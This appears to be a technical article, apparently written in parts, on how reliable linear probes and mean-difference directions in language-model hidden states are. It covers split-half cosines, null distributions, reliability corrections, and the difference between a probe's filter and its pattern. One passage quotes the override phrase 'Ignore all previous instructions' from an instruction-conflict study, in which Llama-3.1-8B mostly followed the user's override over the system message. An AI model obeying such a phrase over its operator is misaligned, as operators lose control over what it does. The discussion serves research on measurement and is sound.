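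A random direction can separate the classes because the formats differ so much. Let δ be the difference between the class means and tr(Σ) the within-class variance summed over all coordinates. The expected squared separation along a random direction, measured in within-class standard deviations, is roughly |δ|²/tr(Σ). If this ratio is 0.062, the separation is about 0.25 standard deviations and the AUROC is 0.57 (or 0.43 if the direction is reversed). Noël's formula predicts an average of 0.57 for a single layer, and the observed average was 0.60. Taking the best of many layers raises the AUROC further. Fixing a decision probe's sign and layer in advance avoids this inflation, because content-free directions would then average 0.5. The spread of their scores still shows how far from chance a content-free direction can land.

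Prompt rendering, the way a program places text in the model's chat format, also affects the comparison. Manek's released code has one version that puts the text in the system message and another that puts it in the user's message, with no record of which produced the published scores. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the published score was 0.211. The control averaged 0.148 with one version and 0.206 with the other, which puts the published score 2.07 or 0.18 standard deviations above the control average. One of the four models exceeded the control by two standard deviations with the system version, and two different models did with the user version.

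The wording used to build a direction matters even more. Noël paired each of six descriptions of a test with each of six descriptions of ordinary use, keeping the tasks identical, to build 36 directions per model. Across four Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, the correlation between score and model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 depending on the wording. Four models are very few, but each wording gave a similar trend when Noël scored it on separate halves of the items. Two directions built with the same wording from different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, compared with 0.37 for different wordings. Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8 per cent of the variance in the scores. A reliable comparison between models would need about nine wordings, even on favourable assumptions, and adding more test items would hardly help.

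These figures apply to directions found by contrasting prompts, so they don't carry over directly to probes trained on a model's choices. A tool-calling probe trained with only one system message could still have the same weakness.

### New templates and domains

Testing a probe on prompts with a different surface form checks more directly whether it depends on that form. Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained probes on one category of conflict and tested them on others. The average balanced accuracy was 0.50 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.56 for gpt-oss-20b. When they trained and tested within one category, the averages were 0.68 and 0.65, compared with 0.95 and 0.93 for all conflicts together. Smaller training sets may explain part of this gap. The rest probably comes from differences between categories, which the attribute classifier can also use.

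A probe that fails to transfer may still have read something real. Mendi and Bent trained a probe on three-line conversations, and it performed near chance on full ones, but new probes trained on the full conversations showed broadly the same pattern as before. In Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues' phone experiments, a probe trained on artificial templates reached only 0.63 on real screens, while probes trained on real screens reached at least 0.77. In both cases, the information was available in the new setting, but the original probe's weights didn't extract it.

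A probe's success is stronger evidence when the prompts make a shortcut fail. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tests probes that predict which capabilities a request needs, using 220 requests with deliberately misleading words. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probes beat a word-count classifier by 12 to 23 points. But *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) reports that evaluation-awareness probes failed when the prompts' format changed. A better-trained probe may still find a signal, since *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that training on pairs that separate format from context recovers genuine information about the context.

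### When the prompt feature is what the model decides on

The prompt feature may, however, be what the model bases its choice on. If the weather assistant calls the service whenever a request contains "tomorrow", a text classifier and a probe will both score 1. The margin is zero, but the model still has to detect the word and turn it into a call. Balp-Straffon and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B followed the system in at most 2 per cent of cases when the user's message began with "Ignore all previous instructions". They combined this wording with every conflict and task, so the wording must have affected the choice. Part of the attribute classifier's 0.80 therefore comes from prompt features that influence the model.

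The reply is right that a strong text baseline doesn't show that the hidden state lacks the decision. Kazei similarly argues that because the model itself refuses, the late hidden state that produces the refusal must encode it. But a strong baseline does limit claims about foresight. If the words of the request predict the call as well as the probe does, the probe may have picked up only a cue in the request rather than the model's choice.

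Matched prompts can separate the two possibilities when requests with the same feature lead to different choices. In the opening example, the requests with "tomorrow" include 80 calls and 20 non-calls, which form 1,600 pairs. The requests without it include 20 calls and 80 non-calls, which form another 1,600. A classifier that detects only the word gives both requests in each pair the same score, so its AUROC falls from 0.80 to 0.50. If the probe still scores 0.70 on these pairs, it must be using information other than the word. Kazei's comparison among questions about recent events uses the same method. In the instruction-conflict data, a researcher could compare only prompts with the same conflict, arrangement and styles, so that no recorded attribute or combination of attributes could help predict the choice.

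Matched prompts can still differ in other ways, such as the task, so the researcher should score a text classifier on the same pairs. Matching also fails if the feature completely determines the choice, because prompts that share the feature then never differ in choice. In that case, observation alone can't separate the feature from the decision, and the researcher has to intervene on the hidden state.

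If the assistant reasons before acting, sampling responses to the same prompt may produce a tool call in one run and a direct answer in another. The two runs have the same hidden state at the last prompt token, but their states differ partway through the reasoning. If a probe ranks the runs correctly at that later point, differences in the prompt can't explain the result. The probe may still be relying on the reasoning written so far, which a text classifier could also use.

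## Measuring whether the direction reproduces

A probe that beats every baseline on matched prompts may still have weights that depend heavily on which requests it was trained on. The split-half cosine measures this dependence. It is the cosine between directions estimated from two halves of the data that share no requests.

### Splitting the items in half

Suppose the weather assistant's data contain 100 requests that led to a call and 100 that didn't. The procedure is then:

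1. Fix the layer in advance, or choose it using other requests.
2. Divide the requests at random into two halves with 50 calls and 50 non-calls each, keeping all examples of a request in the same half.
3. Compute the mean difference in each half.
4. In each half, rescale every coordinate to a standard deviation of one, fit the logistic regression, and divide each weight by its coordinate's standard deviation in that half.
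5. Take the cosine between the two mean differences and, separately, between the two sets of probe weights.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for about 100 random divisions, and average each kind of cosine.

The division by standard deviations in step 4 can change the sign of the cosine. Suppose the rescaled weights are (0.6, 0.6) in one half and (0.6, −0.2) in the other, so their cosine is 0.45. If the two coordinates have standard deviations of 3 and 0.5 in both halves, the weights in the original coordinates are (0.2, 1.2) and (0.2, −0.4), and their cosine is −0.81. The original coordinates are the right ones for this comparison because the mean difference and any steering vector are expressed in them.

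Keeping all prompts about the same item in one half matters as much as keeping them in one fold. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, gave each model descriptions of 768 patients, with 45 versions of the prompt per patient, and kept all of a patient's hidden states in one fold. Splitting such data by prompt would put nearly every patient in both halves, and this overlap would raise the cosine between the two halves' directions.

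Testing whether a probe's direction reproduces requires splitting the requests and fitting a probe to each part. Refitting on the same requests is not enough, because a logistic regression with a penalty on its weights has a single best solution and so gives the same direction each time. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, retrained 864 probes, some of them nonlinear, on stored hidden states with the same random seed and reproduced every accuracy exactly. Changing the batch size or numerical precision, which introduces small rounding differences in the hidden states, changed only 0.076 per cent of the probes' verdicts at the last prompt token. Khatri compared verdicts rather than directions, but the result suggests that the choice of training items is a much more likely source of instability.

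### What cosine to expect by chance

The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions has a standard deviation of about 1/√d, or 0.016 for hidden states of 4,096 numbers. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026), a study of models that process video, gives this figure as a reason not to treat a cosine near zero as evidence that two directions are independent.

The formula assumes that a random direction is equally likely to point anywhere. Directions estimated from hidden states don't meet this assumption, because hidden states vary far more along some directions than others and the sampling error follows the same pattern. If V is the covariance matrix of the error in a mean difference, two estimates that contain only error have a cosine with a standard deviation of roughly:

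√tr(V²) / tr(V)

Here tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With equal variance in all 4,096 directions, the result is again 0.016. If one direction has 1,000 times the variance of each of the others, the result rises to 0.20.

Cosines that arise by chance can be much larger than the simple formula predicts. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compares the mean difference for lying with the mean difference for sycophancy, which is agreeing with a user who is wrong. For each of six models, the paper repeats the comparison with 500 random permutations to measure the chance cosines. Their 95th percentile is between 0.30 and 0.50, depending on the model. For Llama-3.1-8B, the real cosine is 0.437. This is 28 standard deviations above zero by the simple formula, but only slightly above the measured 95th percentile of 0.38.

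A split-half test therefore needs its own null distribution. To build it, the researcher shuffles the labels across requests, runs the whole procedure, including the averaging over divisions, and repeats this a few hundred times. For matched pairs, the researcher instead flips the sign of each pair's difference at random, as Noël did to build content-free directions. The null must include the averaging because an average over many divisions varies less than a single cosine. Probe weights and mean differences need separate nulls because their errors have different covariances.

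Beating this null shows only that the two halves have something in common. With enough data, a split-half cosine of 0.15 could pass, even though the directions from the two halves would be 81 degrees apart.

### Correcting for the smaller samples

Each half contains only half of the data, so the split-half cosine r understates how well the full dataset determines the direction. The Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists developed for mental tests, estimates the agreement between two independent datasets of the full size:

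r_full = 2r / (1 + r)

A simple model shows why this works for mean differences. Each half's estimate is the true mean difference plus an error. In a space with many dimensions, the two errors are usually close to perpendicular to each other and to the true difference. The expected cosine between the estimates is then S/(S + E), where S is the squared length of the true difference and E is the squared length of the error. If S and E are equal, the cosine is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. Doubling the number of items halves E, so the cosine rises to 1/(1 + 0.5) = 0.67, which is also what the earlier formula gives.

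The square root of r_full estimates the cosine between the full-data direction and the true one. In the example it is 0.82, so the full-data direction is about 35 degrees from the true one, even though the directions from the two halves are 60 degrees apart. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) uses the same square root to estimate how well a noise-free prediction could match a survey.

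The correction assumes that both halves share the same true direction, that their errors are independent, and that the squared error halves when the number of items doubles. Mean differences from independent items meet the last condition, but probe weights may not. A logistic regression on 200 requests isn't the average of two regressions on 100 each, and a fixed penalty usually has less influence when there are more data. For probe weights, the uncorrected cosine is therefore safer to report.

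Reliability also limits how similar two different directions can appear. Under the same assumptions, the expected cosine between two estimated directions is the true cosine multiplied by the square root of the product of their r_full values. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) applies similar reasoning to correlations. It measures how irrelevant text changes each model's accuracy on individual questions, and finds almost no correlation between models in these changes. On one set of exam questions, the corrected reliability was at least 0.75 for all eight models, so a true correlation of 0.30 would still have appeared as 0.22 or more. Noise alone therefore can't explain the near-zero correlations. Cheng and colleagues' near-zero cosines between need weights and call weights require the same check, because if each set of weights had a corrected reliability of 0.2, even identical true directions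 would produce an expected cosine of only about 0.2.

### Sentiment directions in three languages

In *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, Said, Oguntade and colleagues compared the two kinds of direction on the same data. They studied the difference between pleased and annoyed messages in English, Hausa and Yoruba, using 100 pairs of messages in each language. Both messages in a pair were about the same topic, and each of the 25 topics had four pairs. The team tested three Gemma 4 models (E2B, E4B and 12B) and AfroLlama V1, using either the hidden state at the final token or the average hidden state over all tokens.

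They used ten topics to choose a layer and the other fifteen to measure agreement. Each division split those fifteen into one half with seven topics (28 pairs) and another with eight (32 pairs). The main results are averages over 100 divisions. The comparison between mean differences and probe weights uses 20 divisions and applies both methods to the same halves at the same layer.

The mean differences agreed more closely than the probe weights in all 23 combinations of model, language and reading method with a usable layer. The gap ranged from 0.089 to 0.542. The table below shows some of the results, with accuracy measured by a separate probe at the same layer, trained on the ten selection topics and tested on the other fifteen.

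| Model and language | Hidden state | Mean difference | Probe weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E4B, English | Final token | 0.877 | 0.676 | 1.000 |
| E2B, English | Final token | 0.858 | 0.516 | 0.983 |
| 12B, Hausa | Final token | 0.609 | 0.148 | 0.808 |
| E4B, Hausa | Average | 0.612 | 0.112 | 0.867 |
| AfroLlama, English | Average | 0.460 | 0.371 | 0.917 |
| E2B, Yoruba | Final token | 0.105 | −0.016 | 0.625 |

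For E2B in English, a probe classified 98 per cent of the messages correctly, but the weights from the two halves were on average about 59 degrees apart, and the mean differences about 31 degrees.

Said and colleagues estimated the uncertainty with the jackknife, removing one topic at a time, recomputing the agreement, and using the spread of the fifteen results. The jackknife suits split-half cosines better than the bootstrap, which could put copies of one topic in both halves. Variation between the random divisions would be a poor measure of uncertainty because every division uses the same fifteen topics. The jackknife intervals for the gap excluded zero in 17 of the 23 combinations.

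The "23 out of 23" result is somewhat weaker evidence than it appears, because the models all read the same messages and the two reading methods use the same hidden states. The comparison also favours the mean difference. Said and colleagues chose each layer for its mean-difference agreement, and the probes might have been more stable at other layers. They also used the same penalty setting throughout, and a stronger penalty might have made the probe weights more stable. They mention both limits and don't claim that mean differences are always more reliable.

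### Training folds that share data

A second study avoids both problems. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) used a technique called patching. They took hidden states from a model's written reasoning and inserted them, one at a time, into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. They labelled a state "recovering" if the model then gave the right answer and "failed" if it didn't. The label therefore records the outcome of an experiment on the hidden state, not a choice the model made.

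They trained probes on 25 reasoning tasks, at three late layers of Llama 3.1 8B and three of Qwen 2.5 7B. They studied only a few layers because patching takes a lot of compute, and they did not choose those layers for having stable directions. They put all hidden states from one question in the same fold and chose the penalty separately for each fold from eight values. At each model's main layer, the average AUROC was 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen.

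Mehrafarin and Konstas used five-fold cross-validation to produce five versions of each direction, then recorded the cosine between the two least similar versions. The median cosine was 0.82 for Llama and 0.84 for Qwen when the directions came from probe weights, and 0.99 for both models when they came from mean differences. They conclude that the mean difference is a stable property of the task and layer, while the weights vary with the training questions.

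A cosine of 0.82 looks high next to the sentiment results, but the two numbers aren't comparable. Each training set contains four of the five folds, so any two of them share three folds, or three quarters of their data. The shared questions contribute the same errors to both directions. If r is the cosine that two separate datasets of the same size would give, and s is the fraction of data they share, then in the simple model above the cosine c between overlapping training sets is:

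c = r + s(1 − r)

With s = 0.75, a mean difference computed from meaningless labels would have a cosine of about 0.75 between folds. Solving for r gives r = 4c − 3, where c is the cosine between folds. A cosine of 0.99 therefore gives an r of 0.96, but 0.82 gives 0.28 and 0.84 gives 0.36.

These conversions are rough, especially for probe weights, whose errors don't add up item by item. They also start from the least similar of ten pairs, so typical values would be higher. But they show that the gap between the two methods is probably much wider than it looks from 0.82 and 0.99, and that a value of 0.82 between cross-validation folds is not a good reason to think the direction is stable.

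Shared data can also make directions for different labels look alike. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) examines a puzzle-solving network that is not a language model. On Sudoku, the probes for row, column and subgrid violations had cosines of about 0.95 with one another, while probes for the same target had a cosine of about 0.71 across random seeds. The paper interprets the similarity between the three violation probes as a sign that they share a direction. That may be right, but if the three probes in each run were trained on the same puzzles, common errors would also raise their cosines. On mazes, several probes reached 78 to 85 per cent accuracy without a reproducible direction.

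### When the mean difference is unstable or misleading

Mean differences have only a relative advantage, and they can also fail to reproduce. For E2B in Yoruba, the main analysis, with 100 divisions, gave an agreement of 0.101 (95 per cent interval −0.100 to 0.302). The sentiment was still weakly predictable at that layer, where the probe's accuracy was 0.625 (interval 0.542 to 0.717).

A general form of the Spearman–Brown formula gives an idea of how much more data would help. With k times as many items per half, the expected agreement is:

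kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If the true agreement is 0.101, reaching 0.9 would take about 80 times as many items per half, or roughly 2,400 pairs. If it is at the top of the interval, about 630 pairs would be enough. If it is zero or below, more data would not raise it to 0.9. A low split-half cosine can therefore mean that the direction doesn't exist or only that the sample is too small, and the Yoruba data can't distinguish between these explanations.

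The mean difference can be unstable even when the probe is accurate. With averaged tokens, AfroLlama's English probe was right on 92 per cent of messages, but the mean differences agreed at only 0.46.

The estimate of agreement can vary widely depending on which topics are used to select the layer and which are used for evaluation. Said and colleagues repeated the analysis with 20 different allocations of topics. For E2B in Yoruba, the agreement ranged from −0.117 to 0.275, and the procedure selected 12 different layers. For 12B in English with averaged tokens, the main allocation gave 0.473, the lowest of all 20, while the median was 0.717. The order of the languages was much steadier. At the final token, English had the highest agreement and Yoruba the lowest in all 77 comparisons with complete results.

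Agreement can also be high because the direction tracks the wrong feature, such as sentence length. To check for this, the team averaged the two hidden states in each pair and subtracted the mean for shorter pairs from the mean for longer ones, then took the absolute cosine between this length direction and the sentiment direction. For AfroLlama in Yoruba with averaged tokens, agreement was highest at layer 2, at 0.943 on the selection topics, but the cosine with the length direction there was 0.997. Choosing a layer by reproducibility alone would have meant picking layer 2 and mistaking a length direction for a sentiment direction.

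Sentence length may be the feature that differs between pleased and annoyed messages. Alternatively, the hidden states at this early layer may vary so much along one direction that almost any contrast points along it, with either sign. Shuffling the labels would help distinguish these explanations. If the second is right, single divisions would often give cosines near 1 or −1 even with meaningless labels.

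The team therefore accepted only layers where the cosine with length was below 0.15. No layer passed for this combination, which left 23 comparisons instead of 24. The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. Across four cut-offs from 0.10 to 0.25, 16 of the 24 combinations kept the same layer, while the other 8 changed layer or had a passing layer at some cut-offs but not others. A researcher could run the same check on a tool-call direction, using prompt length, the presence of a date or any other feature that was useful in a text baseline.

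### Directions from different wordings

Two random halves of a dataset contain the same kinds of prompt, so agreement between their directions doesn't show what would happen with other wording. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) computed mean-difference directions for 36 behaviours of an AI assistant in Llama 2-7B-Chat, using seven prompt formats. The formats varied in whether the prompt included the answer, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, or five worked examples. The cosines between directions for the same behaviour ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, depending on the pair of formats.

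Some of this variation is unsurprising, because Braun read the hidden state at the answer token when the prompt included the answer and at the last prompt token when it didn't. But formats without an answer also disagreed with one another, with cosines of 0.32 to 0.44. In two of these formats, an instruction alone and an instruction with examples, the direction from ten pairs of prompts had a cosine above 0.95 with the direction from 500 pairs for most behaviours. Directions were therefore much more reproducible within a format than across formats. This is probably because every pair for a given behaviour contrasts the same two instructions, so even a few pairs capture the effect of those particular words. Noël's directions for test awareness were similarly sensitive to wording.

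Braun's 500-pair reference includes the smaller sample it is compared with, so these cosines are not split-half cosines either. Without any signal, the expected cosine would be about 0.55 for 150 pairs out of 500, which is the square root of the fraction included. With the standard format, 150 pairs gave a cosine above 0.95 for most behaviours. Under the simple model, this corresponds to a cosine of about 0.86 or more between two separate samples of 150 pairs, which is still high.

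Said and colleagues compared wordings by machine-translating their English messages. For E2B in Hausa at the final token, the direction from native texts and the direction from the translations had a cosine of 0.524. Both directions contain sampling error, so the team estimated the cosine they would expect if the true directions were identical. The split-half cosines were 0.703 and 0.565, which the Spearman–Brown formula corrects to 0.826 and 0.722. The square root of the product of the corrected values gives an expected cosine of 0.772. The interval for the gap between 0.772 and 0.524 runs from 0.042 to 0.454, so sampling error probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

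The same calculation failed for native texts translated into English and back. In all 15 comparisons, the directions from the original and back-translated texts agreed more closely than the reference value should allow. The correction assumes that the errors in the two versions are independent, but they aren't, because the versions contain nearly the same messages.

A researcher could test whether a tool-call direction holds across wordings by giving the two halves of the data different instructions as well as different requests. Comparing the cosine between the two halves' directions with an ordinary split-half cosine would show how much the direction depends on the wording.

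### Choices the model has not yet made

No published study appears to report a split-half cosine for a choice the model has yet to make. The comparison between mean differences and probe weights uses sentiment labels and patching outcomes. Since these two very different labels give the same result, the ordering would probably be the same for tool calls. But the size of the gap there can't be inferred from these results, because it depends on the number of items and how strongly the hidden states differ.

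Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, collected data that would suit the test. They wrote pairs of coding requests that differ in one verb, such as "write" and "discuss", and kept pairs in which the model called a tool for the first request and answered in text for the second. For Qwen3-8B, they averaged the difference between the hidden states at the last prompt token, before the model made its choice, over 300 pairs. Applying this mean difference also changed the model's tool calls for web searches, database queries and emails, where the requests used other verbs.

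That transfer suggests that the vector isn't tied to the coding verbs, but it doesn't show that another sample would produce the same vector. In Braun's experiments, directions with low cosines often had similar effects on the model's behaviour. Comparing vectors from two random halves of the 300 pairs would not fully test this either. The Qwen3-8B requests use five verbs of each kind, so both halves would contain the same verbs, and the vectors might agree only because of them. A stricter test would use different verbs in each half, for example "add" and "discuss" in the first and "build" and "explore" in the second.

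## Why probe weights change between splits while the mean difference holds

A probe's weights depend on the gap between the class averages and on how the hidden states vary among requests with the same label. The mean difference estimates only that gap. To account for the variation, training has to divide by variances, which magnifies sampling errors in the directions where hidden states vary least.

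### Dividing by the variance

Suppose the hidden states for calls and non-calls form two bell-shaped (Gaussian) clouds with different centres, μ₁ and μ₀, but the same shape. The within-class covariance matrix Σ describes that shape. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the single coordinates, and its other entries record how pairs of coordinates vary together. At a hidden state h, the logarithm of the density of calls divided by the density of non-calls is:

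½(h − μ₀)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ₀) − ½(h − μ₁)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ₁)

Multiplying this out gives the term ½hᵀΣ⁻¹h twice, with opposite signs. The two cancel, and what remains is a constant plus w·h. With Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀ for the mean difference, the weights are:

w = Σ⁻¹Δμ

The probability of a call is then the sigmoid of w·h plus a constant, which is the form of a logistic regression. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) proves that logistic regression would find the same direction with unlimited data from such clouds. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) points out that no other score has a higher AUROC under these assumptions.

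If the coordinates vary independently, the formula divides each coordinate of the mean difference by that coordinate's variance. This makes sense for prediction because a gap of 0.1 between the class averages is nearly useless on a coordinate with a standard deviation of 1 but separates the classes well on one with a standard deviation of 0.03. But the researcher has only an estimate of Δμ, and the division also magnifies the errors in that estimate.

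### Two halves with opposite weights

In a two-dimensional example, the coordinates are independent with variances of 1 and 0.01, so Σ = diag(1, 0.01). The class means differ only on the first coordinate, with Δμ = (1, 0). Each half of the data has 50 calls and 50 non-calls, and the researcher knows Σ exactly.

The standard error of a difference between two averages of 50 examples is σ√(1/50 + 1/50), or 0.2σ, which is 0.2 on the first coordinate and 0.02 on the second. Each weight is the difference divided by the variance on that coordinate, so the first error stays at 0.2 while the second grows from 0.02 to 2.

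Now suppose the two halves miss the true value on the second coordinate by one standard error each, in opposite directions. This is an ordinary amount of bad luck. (Errors on the first coordinate matter little for the direction, so the example leaves them out.)

| | First half | Second half | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | (1, 0.02) | (1, −0.02) | 0.999 |
| Probe weights | (1, 2) | (1, −2) | −0.6 |

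The two splits' mean differences are about 2 degrees apart and their probe weights about 127 degrees apart, but both probes predict almost as well as possible. Each has an AUROC of about 0.756, compared with 0.760 for the best possible weights, (1, 0). For Gaussian classes, the AUROC is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and d = w·Δμ/√(wᵀΣw) is the separation between the classes' average scores in within-class standard deviations. Both probes have d = 1/√1.04 ≈ 0.98. Among requests with the same label, the two probes' scores have a correlation of 0.92.

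The scores agree because the second coordinate hardly varies. Its standard deviation is 0.1, so a weight of 2 contributes only 0.2 to the standard deviation of the score, compared with 1 from the first coordinate. Cosine similarity compares only the weights, so it treats a weight of 2 on a nearly constant coordinate as twice as large as a weight of 1 on a coordinate that varies a lot.

The same holds for any number of independent coordinates. With n examples per class in each half, the error in a coordinate's weight has a standard deviation of √(2/n)/σ, so it is largest where the hidden state varies least. Multiplying by σ gives the noise that each coordinate adds to the score, √(2/n), which doesn't depend on the coordinate's variance.

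These contributions are harmless for two coordinates but not for 2,048. Suppose the classes are 3 standard deviations apart along the best direction, giving a best possible AUROC of 0.98. With 50 examples per class, 2,048 coordinates add noise with a total variance of 2 × 2,048/50 = 82 to the score. The separation drops to 9/√(9 + 82) = 0.94, and the AUROC to about 0.75. An unpenalised probe in a space this large would therefore lose accuracy as well as stability. For a probe to predict well with unstable weights, it usually needs a penalty that limits the noise in the score without removing the errors from the weights.

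### Correlated coordinates

Low-variance directions rarely line up with single coordinates. Suppose two coordinates each have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.99. Their sum varies a lot, but their difference hardly varies. The variances along the two diagonals are 1.99 and 0.01, so this is nearly the earlier example rotated by 45 degrees.

If the two coordinates are almost equal on every request, the data determine the sum of their weights but not how to divide it between them. A probe trained on one half of the data might have weights (3, −2), and a probe trained on the other half might have (−2, 3). When both coordinates equal x, either probe gives a score of x, although the cosine between their weights is −0.92. Rescaling each coordinate to a standard deviation of 1 would not help, because both already have that standard deviation.

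Interpreting individual weights as measures of importance would lead to opposite conclusions from these two halves. Averaging the hidden states in each class avoids this problem because each coordinate's average is computed separately from the others.

### An estimated covariance

In practice the researcher also has to estimate Σ, which has about 2.1 million distinct entries for hidden states of 2,048 numbers. Sample covariance matrices exaggerate the difference between high-variance and low-variance directions, and this error especially harms the estimate of the inverse.

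Random matrix theory gives the size of this effect. Suppose 100 independent coordinates each have a true variance of 1. With 200 examples, the variances along the principal directions of the sample range from about 0.09 to 2.9. The smallest, (1 − √0.5)², is that low only by chance, but inverting the sample covariance matrix multiplies the mean difference along that direction by almost 12. Another 200 examples would produce a different set of directions with low sample variance, and the weights would grow along those instead.

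Logistic regression has the same problem, even though it never computes a covariance matrix. It can lower its training loss by using directions in which the training examples of one class happen to lie close together.

When there are fewer examples than coordinates, the sample covariance Σ has no inverse. The usual fix is to add a small positive number λ to its diagonal, which gives the direction (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ, where I is the identity matrix. Sadeghi and Becker show that as λ shrinks to zero, this direction approaches the part of Δμ that is perpendicular to every direction in which the training examples of a class differ from their average. Along it, all training calls get one score and all training non-calls get another, so the two classes appear perfectly separated.

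This would happen with random labels too. With 50 calls and 50 non-calls, the within-class deviations span at most 98 of the 2,048 dimensions, so the training data do not vary within either class in the remaining 1,950 or more. The researcher has no evidence that this would hold for new requests. The limit also discards the part of the mean difference that lies in the 98 dimensions where the hidden states are known to vary.

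### Which examples set the weights

Another way to see the instability is to ask how much each training example contributes. Mehrafarin and Konstas train their probes in a standard way, minimising the average cross-entropy plus (α/2)‖w‖², where α sets the strength of the penalty. At the minimum the derivative with respect to w is zero, which means:

αw = (1/N) · Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ)hᵢ

In this formula, Σᵢ is a sum over the N training examples, yᵢ is the label (1 or 0) and pᵢ is the probability the probe gives to a call. The weight vector is therefore a sum of the training states, each weighted in proportion to the probe's error on it. If the probe gives two calls probabilities of 0.99 and 0.60, its errors are 0.01 and 0.40, so the second call counts forty times as much.

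The mean difference is a weighted sum of the same states, but it weights all calls equally and all non-calls equally. Averaging reduces noise only if many examples contribute. Suppose the probe's error is 0.40 on 10 of 100 training examples and 0.01 on the other 90. With these errors as weights, the effective sample size (the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares) is about 15. The probe therefore averages away noise as if it had about 15 examples, while the mean difference uses all 100.

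This effect grows as a probe fits its training data better. If the classes are separable and there is no penalty, training has no finite solution, because doubling weights that separate the classes always lowers the loss. *Probing the Probes* (2025) therefore uses only the direction of such weights, which converges to the maximum-margin solution. This is the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the classes. It depends only on the examples at the edge of the gap, so moving one of them can turn the boundary.

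When there are far fewer examples than coordinates, however, most training examples may lie on the edge of the gap. That makes it a weaker explanation that the probe relies on a few borderline requests, and a stronger one that it has too little data about the quiet directions. The training data also leave much of the weight vector undetermined. With 100 training requests and 2,048 coordinates, at least 1,948 independent directions are perpendicular to every training state, and adding any of them to the weights changes no training score. Among weight vectors that give the same training scores, the shortest has the lowest penalty, so training selects that one.

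### Filters and patterns

Sampling error isn't the only reason why the two directions differ. In a 2014 paper on brain imaging, Haufe and colleagues distinguished between weights that extract a signal from measurements and a pattern that describes how the signal appears in them. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, apply this distinction to neural networks and call the two directions the filter and the pattern. A linear probe is a filter. To get its activation pattern, one multiplies the weights by the covariance matrix of the hidden state, this time computed over all examples together:

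a = Cov(h)w

Each entry of a is the covariance between one coordinate and the probe's score, so it shows how that coordinate changes as the score rises.

The four weather requests from the beginning show why filter and pattern differ. The calls are at (2, 1) and (4, 2) and the non-calls at (0.5, 1) and (1.5, 2), so the mean difference is (2, 0). The formula Σ⁻¹Δμ gives weights proportional to (2, −3). The second coordinate gets the larger weight in magnitude, although its average is the same in both classes.

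The second coordinate gets that weight because it cancels the variation that the two coordinates share within each class. Statisticians call such a coordinate a suppressor variable. The calls get scores of 1 and 2, and the non-calls get −2 and −3. Someone who reads the weights as differences between the classes would wrongly conclude that calls have a low second coordinate.

The pattern corrects this. Over all four requests, the variances are 1.625 and 0.25 and the covariance is 0.375. Multiplying the covariance matrix by (2, −3) gives (2.125, 0), which points in the same direction as the mean difference.

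This is true of the formula in general. If a share π of the examples are calls, the covariance over all examples is Σ + π(1 − π)ΔμΔμᵀ, where Σ is the within-class covariance and the second term comes from the gap between the classes. Multiplying this by Σ⁻¹Δμ gives a multiple of Δμ. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) notes that the pattern therefore completely removes the influence of suppressor variables in this case, and *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) gets the same result in a two-feature example.

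Sparse probes, in which most weights are zero, are not a reliable alternative. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) explains that the best prediction may need a suppressor variable, so a sparse probe can keep that variable and drop other variables.

A probe's weights cancel noise, so they change when the noise changes. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) says that the noise largely determines the direction of the weights. Suppose a call always moves the hidden state along (1, 0), and the length of the request moves it along (1, 1). A probe that ignores length needs weights perpendicular to (1, 1), such as (1, −1). If requests from another source move the state along (1, 0.5) as they get longer, the weights must change to (1, −2). The mean difference points along (1, 0) in both datasets, provided that requests that lead to a call are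 as long on average as requests that don't.

### Why the pattern is stable too

The pattern is also much more stable than the weights, because multiplying by the covariance undoes the division that magnified the errors. In the example with variances of 1 and 0.01, if the classes are the same size, the weights (1, 2) and (1, −2) give patterns of (1.25, 0.02) and (1.25, −0.02), which have a cosine above 0.999.

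*A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction* (2023) gives another reason, which is that the pattern depends on the weights only through the predictions they produce. Two probes that give the same requests the same scores must therefore have the same pattern, even if their weights differ.

Mehrafarin and Konstas computed the weights, the pattern and the mean difference for each of their 150 probes. The median cosine between the pattern and the mean difference was 0.99 for both models. The weights pointed in a very different direction from both. Their median cosine with the pattern was 0.30 for Llama 3.1 8B (about 73 degrees) and 0.23 for Qwen 2.5 7B (about 77 degrees). The pattern was as stable across training folds as the mean difference.

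These results agree with the theory, but the high cosines for the pattern are weaker evidence than they look. Multiplying by the covariance pulls every vector towards the directions with the most variance. If two uncorrelated coordinates have variances of 100 and 1, the weights (1, 5) and (1, −5) have a cosine of −0.92, but their patterns, (100, 5) and (100, −5), have a cosine of 0.995. The patterns would agree this closely even if the labels were meaningless. A stable pattern therefore needs to be compared with patterns from shuffled labels, just as a stable mean difference does.

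### A difference that more data would not remove

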